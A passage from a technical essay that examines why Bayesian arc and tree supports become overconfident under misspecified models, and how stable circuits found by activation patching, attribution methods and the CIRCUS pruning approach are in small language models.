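Clades that each have a support above 0.5 always fit into a single tree, whereas arcs with a support above 0.5 can form a loop. Any two such clades must occur together in at least one sampled tree, so they are compatible, and clades that are compatible in pairs can always be combined into one tree.

The bootstrap is an older measure. It draws sites at random, with replacement, to build a new table as long as the original, infers the best tree from that table, and repeats this many times. The bootstrap support of a branch is the share of these trees that contain it, a kind of edge frequency. According to *Evolutionary Genetics Is the Backbone of Genomic Epidemiology in Fungal Pathogens*, bootstrap support isn't the probability that the clade is true.

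Posterior support is generally higher than bootstrap support, as Suzuki, Glazko and Nei (2002) noted in *Overcredibility of molecular phylogenies obtained by Bayesian phylogenetics*. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005) found in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* that, on real protein sequences, posterior support reached 100 percent where bootstrap support was about 80 percent. The two numbers measure different things, so this gap doesn't prove that the posterior is overconfident.

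Contradictory results are better evidence that high support can be wrong. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) analysed DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus under several models of evolution. For each model, they listed the trees that made up 99 percent of the posterior. The simplest model's list shared no trees with most of the others. When two lists share no trees, at most one can contain the true tree, yet each has a 99 percent posterior probability of containing it.

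### The star-tree problem

In a star tree, all species descend from a single point, with no internal branches. With four species, there are three ways to add one internal branch, since the first species can pair with any of the other three. If the true tree is a star and the analysis allows only these three resolved trees, one would expect each to get one third of the support when the sequences are long. Steel and Matsen proved in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences* that there is always a chance that one resolved tree gets strong support, however long the sequences are. Falconnet (2009) extended the result to a wider range of priors in *Priors for the Bayesian star paradox*.

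A wrong model of evolution makes the problem much worse. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) simulated sequences on a four-species star tree, letting some sites evolve faster than others, and then analysed the sequences with a model in which all sites evolve at the same rate.

| Sites | Data sets in which one tree has support above 0.95 | Above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 7.9% |
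| 10,000 | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| 100,000 | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 95.3% | 91.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 98.2% | 97.0% |

The three trees are equally good, so the favoured tree is different in different data sets.

One remedy is to include unresolved trees in the analysis. *Generalizing Bayesian phylogenetics to infer shared evolutionary events* did this for two genera of Philippine geckos and found that fully resolved trees with independent splits had a total posterior probability below 0.00003. MC^3 needs no such change, because its graphs already include ones without the arc in question. In the three-variable example, support for the unnecessary connection between X and Z fell as the amount of data increased.

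But this only works if the model is approximately right. In Yang and Zhu's simulation, the internal branch length that best fits unlimited data is 0.010, although the true length is zero. With enough data, each resolved tree would therefore also beat the star tree. The false arc from the squared variable in the CircuitLasso discussion arose in the same way.

### Models that are equally wrong

Yang and Zhu explain the mechanism with a fair coin. Suppose the only two hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 40 percent or 60 percent of the time. Both are wrong by the same amount. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 at each toss.

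A random walk has no tendency to return to zero. After n tosses, its typical distance from zero is about 0.405√n, or 13 after 1,000 tosses and 405 after a million. Support is between 0.01 and 0.99 only when the log odds are between −4.6 and 4.6, which has a probability of 27 percent after 1,000 tosses, 9 percent after 10,000 and 0.9 percent after a million. More data make the posterior more certain, even though the coin provides no evidence for either hypothesis.

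The general result assumes independent observations and two models with the same number of parameters. The posterior goes to 0 or 1, each in half of all large data sets, if two conditions hold:

- the models are equally wrong, meaning that at their best-fitting parameters they have the same expected log-likelihood per observation, which is lower than that of the true distribution;
- they are distinct, meaning that their predictions still differ at those parameters.

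If the predictions coincide at the best-fitting parameters, the support varies from one data set to the next but doesn't concentrate near 0 and 1 in the same way. Misleadingly high support is even less likely between graphs in one Markov equivalence class, because under BGe or BDeu the data never change their log odds.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties behave similarly until there is a lot of data. If the hypotheses are 42 and 60 percent, the first is less wrong, and its support will eventually approach 1. After 1,000 tosses, its average lead is 7.5 log units, but the standard deviation is 11.5, and the worse hypothesis has support above 0.99 in 14.8 percent of data sets. The average lead grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so such errors eventually disappear, but it takes more than 11,000 tosses for them to occur in less than 1 percent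 of data sets.

Yang and Zhu found the same pattern when they gave the true tree a very short internal branch. A wrong tree had support above 0.99 in 3.8 percent of data sets at 1,000 sites and 16.6 percent at 10,000 sites, but this no longer happened at a million sites.

### From trees to arcs

Huggins and Miller showed this effect on arc support in a regression simulation. They generated ten correlated predictors and an outcome that depended only on the cube of the fifth. They fitted linear models with at most two predictors, which is much like limiting a sampler to two parents. Two pairs tied for the best fit, the second and third predictors and the seventh and eighth. In large samples, the posterior concentrated on one pair or the other with equal probability. The four false parents therefore got support near 0 or near 1, depending on the sample, and the only true parent got almost none.

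The risk of high support for a wrong graph depends on which graphs are compared. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich, Ding and colleagues derived how much the log odds of two linear regressions vary between samples. The log odds vary most when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have many parameters that they don't share, and when they underestimate the noise. Comparing two graphs that differ by a single arc is relatively stable because they share most of their parameters, while comparing two parent sets with no common member is riskier.

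Suppose two such sets are the only candidates, start out equally probable, and fit a feature equally well, and the difference in their log-likelihoods on each token has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 300 independent tokens, the support for the first set has a 99 percent chance of lying between 0.01 and 0.99. With 10,000 tokens the chance is 35 percent, and with a million it is 4 percent. A table of arc supports from a million tokens would consist almost entirely of values close to 0 or 1, including for arcs that can't be determined from the data.

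New data would often change such a random result and so expose the problem, but a wrong model can make the same mistake every time. Serra Silva and Telford (2026), in *Are interphylum spiralian relationships resolvable?*, studied five animal groups, including molluscs, flatworms and segmented worms. Published studies have supported each of the 15 possible unrooted trees connecting them.

Serra Silva and Telford simulated two collections of 100 data sets on a tree that left the relationships between the five groups unresolved. They scored all 105 rooted trees with a model that assumes the same amino acids are common at every site. In each collection, a single tree scored best for most data sets (84 percent in one and 98 percent in the other). Both of these trees falsely separated flatworms from the other four groups at the root. Under the correct model, no tree was significantly better than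 the rest. They compared likelihoods rather than posteriors, but a posterior based on the same model would probably favour the same trees.

### Tokens that repeat the same evidence

Suppose the evidence for an arc in a passage has a Bayes factor of 3, meaning the data are three times as probable with the arc as without it. At equal prior odds, the arc's support is 0.75. If the same evidence appears in 20 tokens of the passage and the score treats them as independent, the Bayes factor becomes 3²⁰, about 3.5 × 10⁹, and the support is almost 1.

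Real tokens rarely repeat one another exactly, but even weak dependence between them can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a million tokens come from 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each. If the log-likelihood differences of any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.02, the variance of the total is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, times what it would be for independent tokens. The million tokens then provide about as much evidence as 91,000 independent ones, or about 10,000 if the correlation is 0.2.

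Biologists have considered the same explanation for their high branch supports, since neighbouring sites in a gene can depend on each other. Yang and Zhu doubt that it is the main cause, because sites outside genes should be more independent yet tend to give more extreme posteriors. Dependence is much harder to dismiss for text, because a document's topic affects most of its tokens.

Oelrich and colleagues give an example from brain research in which the unit of resampling matters. In a study of how three brain regions interact when people hear speech, the posterior probability that the sound signal enters through one particular region was 1.00. They resampled the 25 participants 10,000 times, keeping each person's data together. In a noticeable share of the samples, the evidence was conclusive for a different region. They had also removed one participant whose data were a copy of another's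 and would have been counted twice.

### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller's remedy is to average the posterior over many resampled data sets. This is called bagging. For arcs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw M rows at random, with replacement, from the N rows of the table.
2. Run the sampler on these rows and record the support for each arc.
3. Repeat this B times and average the supports.

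In the coin example, suppose 520 of 1,000 tosses come up heads. A fair coin gives at least that many about 11 percent of the time. The ordinary posterior gives odds of 11 million to one for the 60 percent hypothesis. With M = N, the bagged support for that hypothesis is about 0.90, because roughly one in ten resampled data sets favours the other one. With M = N^0.75, or 178 tosses, it is about 0.69.

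With M = N, the bagged support for one of two equally wrong models is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in large data sets, so it exceeds 0.9 in one case out of ten. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, the support approaches 0.5. Huggins and Miller recommend M = N^0.95 by default, and M = N^0.75 when the model is clearly wrong and there are plenty of data. For a million rows, M would be about 500,000 or 32,000, respectively.

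Bagging made the whale results much more consistent. The posteriors from two models typically overlapped by 30 to 50 percent, whereas before they had often not overlapped at all. Bagging requires about 100 runs instead of one, although they can run in parallel. On the largest network in the Gibby tests, 100 runs in sequence would take about an hour, compared with 34 seconds for one. Bagged supports are also somewhat too conservative if the model is correct.

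Bagging can also create false connections between sparse features. In the Gemma example with 10,000 tokens, two features that were active together on a single token had support below 0.0001 under the sparse prior. But a resampled table of the same size contains that token at least four times in about 2 percent of cases, and the pair then looks strongly connected. By the same approximation as before, its bagged support is about 0.03. Over the 85 million pairs expected to coincide once by chance, this gives about 2.5 million false connections. Drawing only 1,000 tokens makes such repetition rare, but a real connection with four joint activations would then keep only 0.4 of them on average.

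A bagged support of 0.9 is the arc's posterior probability averaged over resampled tables, not its probability given the observed data. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* justifies this averaging by Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs when the evidence itself is uncertain. The resampled tables stand in for the data sets that one might have seen. The average is better suited to judging whether another researcher with new data would reach a similar conclusion.

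Bagging doesn't correct a consistent bias. If 98 percent of new data sets favour the same wrong tree, most resampled ones will probably favour it too. Likewise, the false arc from the squared variable would still have a bagged support near 1 in a large sample.

### Resampling whole documents

Resampling single tokens breaks up the documents and makes the tokens look independent. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) remarks that applying bagging to weakly dependent data "does not seem straightforward". Huggins and Miller suggest resampling blocks of neighbouring observations, but their theory covers only independent observations.

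For activations, the natural block is a document, so one draws documents with replacement and keeps all the tokens of each. An arc that depends on three unusual documents then disappears from the samples that omit them. This requires many documents, since 20 documents provide only 20 independent units, however long they are. If documents come from the same website or copy one another, the blocks have to be larger than one document.

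The score still treats the tokens within each sample as independent, so most supports in a single run will be close to 0 or 1. An arc's average support across runs is therefore roughly the share of resampled collections in which its support is close to 1. This average is a useful measure of stability, but it is closer to an edge frequency than to a posterior probability.

Another option is to keep one random token per document, which makes the rows independent if the documents are independent. The ordinary posterior then needs no correction for dependence, but 2,000 documents give only 2,000 rows. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 would be active in about two rows.

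### Tempered likelihoods

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior. With w = 0.1, ten observations count roughly as much as one did before. For BDeu, tempering multiplies all the counts by w. The score still splits into one term per variable, so a run of MC^3 takes no longer than usual. For the passage counted 20 times, w = 1/20 restores the Bayes factor of 3 exactly.

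Choosing w is difficult. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several methods, including some that match the width of the posterior to the variation between resampled data sets. A single w can't in general give the right uncertainty for every parameter. In the example with 500-token documents, a correlation of 0.02 requires a w of about 1/11, and a correlation of 0.2 requires about 1/101. A feature for legal language may persist through a whole document, while one for commas switches on and off, so a w that suits arcs between topic features would discard most of the evidence about punctuation.

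Also, a fixed w only postpones the polarisation. It multiplies each step of the random walk by w, but the walk continues. With w = 0.1, the coin's posterior is as extreme after 100,000 tosses as the ordinary posterior is after 1,000. To prevent polarisation, w would have to shrink as the data grow.

*The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) proposes an adjustment of this kind for confidence intervals. It divides the test statistic by a measure of how badly the best-fitting model fits. This measure approaches 1 if the model is right, so dividing by it has little effect, but grows in proportion to the sample size if the model is wrong, which stops the statistic from growing with the sample size. A version for causal graphs would need a measure of fit that works for thousands of variables that are mostly zero.

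Tempered support is the probability that someone would assign to an arc if they had decided in advance to trust the data only partly. Two researchers with the same activations, graphs and prior can report 0.99 and 0.7 for the same arc if they choose different values of w, so w has to be reported with the supports.

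## Circuits that change when the prompts change

Activation patching needs no statistical model of the activations, so it shouldn't suffer from the overconfidence that a wrong model causes. But the circuits it finds can change a lot when researchers use different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and suggest that a method could return a posterior over graphs instead of a single circuit. How to interpret such a posterior depends on why the circuits differ.

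### From patching scores to a circuit

The experiments use pairs of prompts. For indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt x might be "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to", which calls for "Anna". The corrupted prompt x′ replaces the second "Tom" with "Paul", so "Anna" is no longer the only sensible answer. To test an edge e, researchers run the model on x but make this one edge carry the value it has on x′. The edge's score is the change in the output:

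S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Mₑ is the value that the edge carries. Y measures the output, here the model's raw score (logit) for "Anna" minus its logit for "Tom". Researchers average S over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest averages, positive or negative.

Méloux and colleagues put the cost of exact scores at 2 × edges × prompts runs of the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would take 6.5 million runs, or about half that if one reuses the unpatched runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with a linear approximation:

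S ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every edge. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, count two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together.

The approximation fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose Y equals the edge's value up to 1 and then stays flat, and patching lowers the value from 3 to 0. The output falls by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes a related failure when Y is the KL divergence from the unpatched output. The divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

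EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the flat-output example, multiplying the average gradient of 1/3 by the change of −3 in the edge's value gives the correct score of −1. But EAP-IG weights every point equally, even if the activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. They construct a case in which EAP-IG scores one branch of a computation 11 percent higher than another, although patching the first branch changes the output only two thirds as much as patching the second.

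### Overlap between circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first.

Computing exact scores was feasible only for GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. An edge with a constant effect on 80 percent of prompts and none on the rest would have this spread, but so could an edge whose effect varies smoothly. For EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

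Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of a wide spread in scores, so a wide spread doesn't by itself make a circuit unstable. Suppose an edge's true average score is 20 percent above the cutoff, and we draw samples of 100 prompts. Its average score falls below the cutoff in fewer than one sample in 2,000 if the standard deviation is half the mean, but in about one in five if it is twice the mean. The noise that EAP adds can therefore destabilize a circuit more than the variation in the exact scores does.

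To measure the effect on whole circuits, the researchers ran EAP-IG on each of 100 bootstrap data sets. They also tried newly generated data sets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the Jaccard index (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that occur in either circuit), averaged over pairs of circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
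| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its bootstrap average exceeds 0.8. Only GPT-2 small on agreement meets that threshold, and its result is odd because the study reports a KL divergence of zero between the circuit's output and the model's, even though the two give different answers on 8 percent of prompts.

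The study concludes that circuits are more robust to new wording than to resampling. This is hard to explain, because two bootstrap data sets should differ about as much as two new data sets of the same size. On IOI, the Llama circuits also disagree with the full model on 66 percent of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15 percent with new data sets. Something besides the sampling, such as the amount of data, probably differed between the tests.

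Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. The researchers ran seven combinations of settings on Llama-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median one. On Greater-Than, one ten-edge circuit shared only three edges with the 28-edge median circuit. On IOI, a nine-edge circuit shared one edge with the six-edge median circuit. However, all seven IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so none of them explains the behaviour well.

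Méloux and colleagues call their bootstrapped circuits a "first approximation" of a posterior over graphs and leave a proper Bayesian version to future work. The bootstrap captures only the uncertainty from a limited sample of prompts under one choice of settings. Measuring that uncertainty might not require a distribution over graphs. With exact scores, one could calculate for each edge the probability that its average score over all prompts exceeds the cutoff.

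### Templates with separate circuits

Wu and colleagues looked for the sources of this variation in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. For each task they drew four data sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and kept sentence templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, so part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. But CEAP's circuits weren't consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. Patching the discarded edges moves the remaining activations off the path used to score them.

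The researchers then found a circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also reports that circuits depend on the prompt format, using a method that traces each prompt's circuit from one run without patching. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can try every template. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding one impossible.

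The two studies compare different things, so this need not conflict with the average overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues average the scores over a whole data set before they choose the edges. Averaging over a steady mix of templates can give the same circuit even if the model doesn't use that circuit on any single prompt.

Wu and colleagues also give an example of a circuit that fails on another prompt. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" have a Jaccard index of 0.13. With the senators' circuit, the model prefers the wrong verb form after "The teachers the parent". The researchers interpret this as a reversal of the intended effect, but the circuit may have had no effect. An empty circuit would leave the output at its value for the corrupted prompt, where the other verb form is correct, and they don't report that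 value. The teachers' circuit reproduced 73 percent of the full model's preference on the senators' prompt.

### Different edges, similar accuracy

Exchanging circuits between prompts is a better way than counting shared edges to test whether a model uses the same mechanism for them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, exchanged circuits systematically for a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

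In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and pairs from different bands averaged 0.366. To test whether edges found in only one band's circuit were specialised for that band, the researchers added them to the core that all conditions shared. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band.

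A control experiment shows that the test can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

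The circuits in the main experiment weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands got 72 percent of the rarer words right, while circuits from the rarer bands got 92 percent of the more common words right. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. The task has only one rule, so their result doesn't rule out different mechanisms for the templates Wu and colleagues studied.

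Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that different circuits share one mechanism. Mahale held the model and task fixed (GPT-2 small and IOI) and varied seven analytic choices, including the scoring method, the replacement values and the measure of circuit quality. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers are mainly responsible and how many components take part, as a company might file under the EU AI Act.

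Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28 percent) placed it in late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of its edges.

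Mahale then checked whether the circuits solved the same prompts. They agreed on 60 percent of them, almost exactly the rate expected from their accuracy alone. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

The low accuracy of the smallest circuits partly explains this result. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names, so they couldn't be expected to agree. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95 percent accurate. Their remaining errors may have come from the different replacement values, which Makou and colleagues held constant.

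Makou and colleagues also compared individual answers and found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. But their circuits were 88 to 96 percent accurate on average, and circuits this accurate would agree on 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence for one mechanism therefore comes mainly from the exchange tests. Running those tests on the accurate circuits in Mahale's collection would show whether the two studies really disagree.

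### Three explanations for a support of 0.5

An edge with a support of 0.5 may be uncertain because there are too few prompts. More prompts of the same kind would then move its support towards 0 or 1. A posterior over graphs is designed to represent this kind of uncertainty.

Possibly, two routes carry the same signal, and a circuit with either one reproduces the behaviour. If small circuits have higher prior probability, the posterior may split evenly between a graph with one route and a graph with the other. Each route then gets a support of 0.5, as if only one existed, although the network contains both. As with near-duplicate features, more prompts may eventually push one route's support towards 1, even though the other is still in the network. Makou and colleagues find direct evidence that repeated extractions vary and that several small circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. They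 consider independent routes inside the model plausible but unproven, because proving they exist would require ablating several circuits.

The mechanism may also differ between inputs. MC^3 assumes that every row of the table comes from the same graph, so it cannot represent an arc that exists only for some prompts. An arc that is active on half the prompts can have a support close to 1 rather than 0.5.

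Suppose a feature T depends on an earlier feature A in prompts of one format, with a correlation of 0.6, and is unrelated to A in prompts of another format. Both features have variance 1, and each format has 100 prompts. The correlation over all 200 prompts is 0.3. If the graphs with and without A→T have equal prior probability, the BIC approximation gives the arc a support of 0.999. With 1,000 prompts, the support is practically 1. A and T are related in the combined data, but a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that T depends on A in every prompt.

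A mixture of graphs would divide the prompts into groups and give each group its own graph. If the groups matched the two formats, A→T would have a support of practically 1 for half the prompts and 0.09 for the other half. A researcher who knows the formats can get the same result by running the sampler on each format separately.

Without labels, the groups are much harder to find, because one pair of values for A and T gives little information about a prompt's format. A mixture model can also find groups unrelated to the mechanism. With SAE features, for example, a Gaussian mixture might separate the prompts on which a feature is zero from those on which it is active.

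Exact patching scores show such differences more directly. An edge with a constant effect on half the prompts and none on the other half has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and a histogram of its scores would have two separate peaks.

### Why not patch every edge?

Researchers with access to the network don't need to infer an arc from recorded activations if they can feasibly patch that edge exactly. Patching tests the arc directly, doesn't require every common cause to be in the table, and can show an effect on a single prompt.

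Compute is often the main obstacle. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Graphs built from SAE features, as in the CircuitLasso study, have far more edges.

However, patching one feature in layer 11 shows its effect on every feature in layer 12 at once, so the number of runs grows with the number of source features, not the number of arcs. With that study's 32,768 features per layer, patching each source feature on 100 prompts would take about 3.3 million partial runs for one pair of layers, compared with 100 runs to record the activations.

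Gradient methods avoid most of this computation, but they only approximate the patching experiment. When Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy in the four larger Pythia models. ACDC, which patches edges exactly, recovered at least 79 percent. Observational support and EAP scores are therefore both estimates, and EAP isn't necessarily more reliable.

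### Components that compensate

Even exact patching can understate a component's importance, because later components may compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer can make another increase its contribution, and raised the question of which of the two should count as responsible for the output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later components. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The 0.3 difference is self-repair. They found it in many later layers of several models. Its size varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from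 LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Instead of removing a neuron's signal completely, they changed its strength λ in steps from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They then measured the contribution E of later components to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

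E(λ) = own contribution + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that the slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights because they oppose the signal. A counterweight already does this in a normal run, so removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. In one check, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, although the two studies used different tasks and measures. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components because they write words for truth or falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

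If this explanation is right, recorded activations should also contain evidence of counterweights. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit for each unit of its signal, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.3. Ablating one unit of the signal then lowers the logit by 0.2, and regressing the logit on the head alone also gives a coefficient of 0.2. A regression that includes the counterweight recovers the 0.5, provided that the counterweight also varies for other reasons. Patching the head while holding the counterweight at its original value gives 0.5 too. Self-repair therefore makes it important to choose carefully what an experiment holds fixed, but it doesn't make observation preferable to experiment.

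### When support and patching should agree

Arc support and patching can agree only if they measure the same effect. An arc A→T represents a direct effect of A on T, while circuit studies usually measure an edge's effect on the model's final answer. For example, a feature for plural nouns may strongly influence a later feature for lists without changing the verb the model chooses. The arc between them would then have high support and a patching score near zero, and both results would be correct.

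The right comparison is to patch A, hold T's other parents fixed and measure the change in T. In a linear model, changing A from a to a′ changes T by b(a′ − a), where b is the coefficient of A in the regression for T. The regression should find roughly the same b if

- the table contains all common causes of A and T;
- A has a similar effect in all the prompts;
- A varies enough independently of T's other parents;
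- the patched value lies within the range that A takes in the data;
- both methods treat token positions in the same way.

With enough prompts, an arc with a sizeable b should then have support near 1, and an arc with b = 0 should have low support.

If the arc from A to T has a support of 0.99 but patching A across its normal range never changes T, the patch is the better evidence. The support probably comes from a common cause missing from the table or from a curved relationship that the linear model fits badly. If patching A changes T but the arc has low support, there may be too few prompts, A may hardly vary in them, or the support may be split between A and a near-copy of it. The patch may also have pushed A to a value it never takes in normal use, in which case the effect is real but may play no part in how the model handles ordinary text.

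## Edge frequencies across pruning choices in CIRCUS

A circuit can change with the prompts, as Méloux and colleagues found, and with the settings of the method. *CIRCUS*, a 2026 paper by Swapnil Parekh, is about the settings. Parekh prunes one graph of a model's computation in several ways and scores each edge by the share of pruned graphs that contain it. Like arc support, the score comes from counting graphs and runs from 0 to 1, but Parekh's graphs differ only in how severely he pruned them.

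### Attribution graphs

CIRCUS starts from an attribution graph, which maps how a model arrived at its next token on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one by replacing the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs' outputs using sparse features. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the candidate next tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

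A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of s on t. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes these effects linear, so the edges into t add up to t's total input.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continues with "DAG". Three paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for saying a word's first letter, and end at the output "DAG".

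Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute weight of each edge by the total absolute weight of all edges entering the same target. To calculate a node's influence, they multiply these shares along each route from the node to the output, then add up the routes. If the output gets half its input from T, and T gets 60 percent of its input from A, this route adds 0.3 to A's influence. They keep the nodes that make up about 80 percent of the total influence, recalculate, and keep the edges that make up about 98 percent of the remaining influence. They call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to get readable graphs.

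The prompt and the transcoder determine each weight exactly, so the weights are not estimates from a sample. Pruning only decides which edges are large enough to show. The graph can still be wrong about the original model, because the transcoder may reach the same output through a different computation. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

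### One graph pruned many times

CIRCUS replaces the single pair of thresholds with a list of B pairs:

1. Calculate the attribution graph for a prompt once.
2. Prune it separately with each pair of thresholds.
3. Give each edge a score, s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B.
4. Keep the edges with a score of 1, which form the consensus circuit.

Parekh applied this to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small language models with public transcoders. The latest version of *CIRCUS*, from ICML 2026, reports that the consensus is 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs and retains 86 percent of the full graph's influence. The March 2026 version gives a factor of about 40 and, for one prompt, 78 percent. It also lists that prompt's results for each setting.

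| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes pruned to 60% of influence, edges to 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| Nodes 80%, edges 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Nodes 90%, edges 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Union of the three | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus of the three | 625 | 0.78 |
| Union cut to its 625 most influential edges | 625 | 0.73 |

The union has the same number of edges as the largest of the three graphs, and the consensus has the same number as the smallest. The graphs are therefore nested, with the smallest contained in the middle one and the middle one contained in the largest. The consensus is the graph that the most severe pruning setting produces on its own.

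Several of the March results follow from this nesting. Parekh checks that the consensus retains at least as much influence as the worst single setting, and the consensus passes on all 20 prompts. If the graphs are nested on every prompt, this check can't fail, because the consensus is one of the three graphs. Edges in all three graphs have about 70 times the average influence of edges in only one, but each setting already selects edges by influence. The low overlap between the graphs (an average Jaccard index of 0.13) reflects only their different sizes.

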